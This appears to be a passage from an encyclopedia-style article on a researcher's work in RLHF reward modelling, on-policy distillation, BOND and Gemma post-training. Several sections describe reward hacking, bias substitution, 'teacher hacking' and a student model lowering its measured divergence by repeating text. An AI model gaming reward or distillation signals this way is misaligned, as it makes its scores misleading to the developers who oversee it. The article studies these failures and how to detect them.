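Other researchers have since tested parts of WARP and proposed different remedies for the problems that WARM addresses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested WARP's last stage as one way to choose the starting policy for each round of repeated RLHF. Starting again from the supervised model wastes the earlier training, while continuing from the latest policy can keep bad behaviour that later rounds don't undo. WARP's last stage is a compromise that mixes old and new parameters.

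Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dealt with drift by retraining the reward model. They argue that even unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's answers would not solve the problem, because the reward model that best fits those answers is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's answers. This part of the error should remain with WARM, because all of its reward models learn from the same comparisons.

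Their method periodically pauses reinforcement learning and retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those between answers that the current policy is likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write each of two answers, the comparison between them counts nine times as much. On the Reddit task that Ramé and colleagues had used, the method beat standard RLHF without any new labels.

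Biases that all reward models share need another approach. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite WARM and WARP as remedies based on model merging, but their own method changes what the reward model learns. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the user's request from the answer alone. Padding and flattery reveal little about the request, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the answer strays from the request. Adding this signal to the training of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B raised its accuracy on a standard test from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. The signal can mislead when the right answer is a refusal, which may look off-topic. The researchers switch the signal off when it disagrees too strongly with the human preference.

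Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward of a small language model. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text), but the model's answers expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing bias reported enough evidence to show which had happened.

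They recommend testing the trained policy and measuring changes in its length, confidence and flattery. WARM does not target a particular bias, so their result does not apply to it directly. WARM does test the trained policies, but it reports overall scores and win rates. If a policy had stopped padding its summaries and become overconfident instead, those figures would reveal this only if PaLM-L or the control model penalized overconfidence.

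## What did he work on in distillation and the Gemma models?

Vieillard co-wrote papers on two training methods that Google later used for its Gemma models. In on-policy distillation (2023), a small language model learns from a larger model's feedback on text the small model generated. BOND (2024) trains a model to generate, in one attempt, the kind of response that best-of-N sampling would select from several. A third paper (2025) examined a failure of distillation that resembles reward hacking.

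### Letting the student write

Large models are expensive to run, so developers train smaller "student" models to imitate a large "teacher" model. The student usually trains on a fixed set of texts, written by people or generated by the teacher, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

Problems start when the student has to write alone. Suppose it is summarizing an article about an arrest and begins with "The judge", although the article mentions no judge. None of its training texts contained this mistake, so it never learned how to recover from it, and the rest of the sentence will probably be wrong too. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues therefore had the student write the text and trained it to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. Robotics researchers already trained machines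 to imitate experts in this way, but it was unusual for language models.

The training objective is to minimize

(1 − λ) · D(fixed texts) + λ · D(student's texts),

where D is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, averaged over the tokens of each text, and λ is the share of student-written text. Ordinary distillation has λ = 0, and fully on-policy distillation has λ = 1. An earlier method, ImitKD, had mixed the two kinds of text, but its creators did not try using the student's texts alone.

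Each update changes how the student would continue a text, without accounting for how the update affects the student's chance of writing that text. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this makes training simpler and more stable than in MiniLLM, a method from the same period that treats distillation as reinforcement learning. The teacher's feedback is useful only if the student already writes reasonably well, so the researchers started with students that had undergone supervised fine-tuning.

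### Which divergence to use

A small student model often cannot match its teacher exactly, so the choice of divergence determines which errors it makes. Suppose that after "The suspect was", the teacher gives "arrested" and "detained" a probability of 49 percent each and "released" 2 percent. One student gives these three words 30, 30 and 40 percent, and another gives them 96, 2 and 2 percent.

*Forward KL*, the usual choice, weights each word by the teacher's probability. It is 0.42 for the first student and 1.24 for the second, which almost never produces the word "detained". *Reverse KL* weights each word by the student's probability. It is 0.90 for the first student, which produces "released" far too often, and 0.58 for the second. Training with forward KL thus pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, at the risk of errors, while reverse KL pushes it towards safe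 choices with less variety. Agarwal and colleagues also tried the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be adjusted between the two.

The best divergence depended on the task. Forward KL did well on school mathematics, while reverse KL was much better for general instruction-following. The Jensen–Shannon versions did best in translation, though their lead shrank with a larger student.

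### Results with small models

The teacher was a version of Google's T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. Averaged over the three student sizes, the gains from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times those from the common distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school mathematics.

The method also needed less data. On the XSum collection of BBC articles, the smallest student did better after training on 5 percent of the articles, without any of the human-written summaries, than after ordinary distillation on the whole collection. In mathematics, once more than 25 percent of the training text was written by the student, accuracy generally rose with that share, and it was highest when the student wrote all of the text.

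A general-purpose student improved much less. It gained 1 percentage point on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and 2 points on a collection of harder tasks. The student had started at 35.6 percent on MMLU and the teacher scored 52.4 percent, so most of the gap remained. All these models were also far smaller than the chatbots of the time, so the paper alone could not show that the method would work on models that large.

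The researchers also combined distillation with reinforcement learning. They maximized

(1 − α) · reward − α · D(student's texts),

with the entailment reward that Roit and colleagues had used for factual consistency. RLHF normally keeps the model near its own starting point, but here the penalty pulls it towards a better model. The student's summaries were more consistent with the articles than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger. They also overlapped more with the reference summaries than those from Roit and colleagues' method did. A larger α increased the overlap but reduced the gain in consistency. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had done distillation and reinforcement learning at the same time before.

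By April 2026, there was enough follow-up work to warrant a survey. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites versions for models that process images, for agents, and for *self-distillation*, in which a model is its own teacher.

### Teacher hacking

Some form of distillation had become a common stage of post-training by early 2025. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) gives Gemma 2 as an example, along with Zephyr and DeepSeek-V3 from other developers, but does not distinguish between distillation on fixed texts and on texts written by the student. Daniil Tiapkin did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, and Vieillard is fifth of the seven authors.

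Vieillard and his co-authors start from the observation that a teacher model, like a reward model, only approximates what people want. If a teacher tends to invent job titles in its summaries, a student that also invents them will match the teacher more closely but write worse summaries. They use the term *teacher hacking* for when a student keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the behaviour the teacher was supposed to represent.

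A student that hacks its teacher still matches it on new prompts, unlike a student that has overfitted in the ordinary way, which matches it only on the training prompts. A developer who tests only for agreement with the teacher will therefore not notice the hacking.

To detect the problem, the researchers needed to know the right behaviour exactly. They let a third model, the *oracle*, define it. The oracle was a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, and the experiment had two stages:

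1. The teacher and the student both learned from a small set of the oracle's answers. For XSum, this set covered 25,000 prompts.
2. The student then learned from the teacher alone, on a larger set of prompts (200,000 for XSum).

During the second stage, they measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts that neither stage had used. Teacher hacking occurs whenever the student's distance from the oracle grows while its distance from the teacher shrinks.

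Teacher hacking occurred when the student learned from a fixed set of teacher answers. In one run, a 250-million-parameter student was trained on XSum with answers from an 800-million-parameter teacher, making 50 passes over the same answers. The student's KL divergence from the teacher fell throughout, from about 13 to 9. Its divergence from the oracle fell and then rose, but varied by only about 1 around a level of about 19, so the harm in this run was modest.

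Developers have no oracle in practice, but the researchers found a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require one. At first, the student's distance from the teacher shrank polynomially with training time, which gives a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Teacher hacking appeared when training departed from that line.

Teacher hacking did not occur when either the student or the teacher wrote new answers for every training pass. The researchers identify the diversity of the data as the key factor. For developers who cannot generate text during training, they recommend the cheaper options of using more varied prompts and preparing more teacher answers in advance.

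Letting the student write can create a different problem. According to *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a student can reduce its measured distance from the teacher by repeating itself. After several repetitions of a passage, the teacher also assigns a high probability to another one, so the two models agree even though the text is worthless. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence by a factor of 63. The teacher's predictions also became more certain, which left almost no signal to correct the student where correction was most needed.

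This is compatible with the earlier result because the two papers concern different weaknesses. Tiapkin and colleagues studied a teacher that gives wrong guidance on ordinary text, while *Mismatch Matters* covers the case where the student writes text on which the teacher's guidance is useless. Fresh student-written answers help with the first problem but make the second possible.

### BOND: best-of-N in a single attempt

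Best-of-N sampling requires no further training, but it uses a lot of computation because the language model has to write N answers for every one it delivers. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write the kind of answer best-of-N sampling would select in a single attempt. Vieillard is fifth of the paper's twenty authors.

They first worked out how often best-of-N sampling would deliver each possible answer y:

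π_N(y) = π_ref(y) · p(y)^(N−1) · c(y)

Here π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, and p(y) is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than y. The correction c(y) accounts for the chance of writing the same answer more than once. It lies between 1 and N, and is close to N when any particular answer is rare. With N = 4, an answer that beats 90 percent of the others becomes about 2.9 times as likely, a median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer that beats 10 percent becomes 1/250 as likely.

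The formula has the same form as the KL-regularized policies in Vieillard's doctoral work, and Sessa and colleagues cite a 2020 paper of his for it. Apart from the correction, best-of-N sampling gives the same result as RLHF with the reward ln p(y) and a KL penalty of weight 1/(N−1), which gets weaker as N grows.

This reward depends only on an answer's rank, so an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores extremely high gains no more than any other top answer. The logarithm also emphasizes avoiding bad answers, since moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile earns as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the method more resistant to reward hacking. Neither property helps if the reward model ranks the wrong answers at the top.

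To move the model towards this target, they minimize the *Jeffreys divergence*, a weighted average of forward and reverse KL. The forward part makes the model imitate the best of several sampled answers, and the reverse part is a form of reinforcement learning. In tests on XSum with N = 8, weighting the two parts equally brought the model close to the target in both forward and reverse KL, which neither part achieved alone.

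Training with a large N would still take a lot of computation, so they reach it in small steps. The best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the best of four. Ten such rounds correspond to N = 1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, replaces the separate rounds with a gradual process. The model learns to match the best of two answers from an anchor, whose parameters are a moving average of the model's own, as in WARP. Each prompt requires only three answers, one from the model and two from the anchor. In the reinforcement-learning part, the model's answer gets a penalty of ln 16, about 2.8, if it scores below both anchor answers, and no penalty otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.69, the same as the ideal reward would give.

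Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Gemma 7B. They ran REINFORCE with four KL penalties, from 0.001 to 1, and the results varied greatly with the penalty. J-BOND reached a higher reward than any of these runs at the same KL divergence from the original model, and its reward kept rising without a fixed penalty. J-BOND has its own settings, though, including how fast the anchor moves. More importantly, the same reward model was used to train the policies and to score them, so the curves don't measure how much of the gain was reward hacking.

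Sessa and colleagues report that J-BOND had already been used to train Gemma 1.1, the programming model CodeGemma 1.1, and RecurrentGemma, which has a different architecture. In human comparisons, Gemma 1.1 7B beat a Mistral model of similar size on safety and instruction-following, but the two models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the result can't be credited to J-BOND alone.

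### What the Gemma reports document

The first report, *Gemma* (2024), lists Vieillard in its acknowledgements. The group's methods are easier to trace in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), but harder again in its report on Gemma 4. The table covers only post-training.

| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | On the student's own texts, citing Agarwal and colleagues | An "improved version", citing the same paper | Not mentioned |
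| BOND | Not named, but the RLHF algorithm is "similar" to that of Gemma 1.1 | An improved version | Not mentioned |
| WARM and WARP | Not named, but the team averages models, citing Ramé and colleagues | Improved versions of both | Not mentioned |
| Vieillard | Author | One of 16 co-first authors | Core contributor |

Gemma 2 probably used a form of BOND, since Gemma 1.1 did. Gemma 2's reward model was about ten times larger than the policy. The team also used distillation to pre-train the two smaller models. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The test used ordinary distillation on existing text, so it is not evidence for the on-policy method.

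The Gemma 3 report is the only one that names all the methods. The team distilled the models from a large teacher, then applied reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. The scores based on human feedback came from averaged reward models, as in WARM. For programming and mathematics, the team could run the code or compare the answer with a known solution, so those rewards depended less on a model imitating human judgment.

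Google DeepMind also tested whether a small student learns better from a small teacher, as earlier studies had suggested. In pre-training, the smaller teacher was better for short runs and the larger one for long runs. The team suspects that a weaker teacher has a regularizing effect that matters less as training goes on.

In blind comparisons by users of the website Chatbot Arena, the largest Gemma 3 model had a rating of 1338, against 1220 for the largest Gemma 2 model. Under the site's rating system, that gap means Gemma 3 would win about two thirds of direct comparisons between the two. The team credits its new post-training with much of the progress in mathematics, conversation and instruction-following, but the report contains no experiment that removes BOND, WARM or WARP to measure what each contributed. It also doesn't explain how the "improved versions" of these methods differ from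 the published ones.

For Gemma 4, the team writes only that post-training was similar to that of Gemma 3, but added a *thinking mode*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The methods may well have stayed in use, but the report neither names them nor cites the papers. On the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 89.2 percent and Gemma 3 scored 20.8, but we can't tell from these scores whether the methods were kept, because Gemma 3 had no thinking mode.

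Vieillard's place in the lists is also hard to interpret. The Gemma 3 report lists him fourth among its co-first authors, in an unexplained order that is not alphabetical. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists him and most of the same colleagues as contributors, below the core contributors. None of these lists shows who worked on which part of the training.
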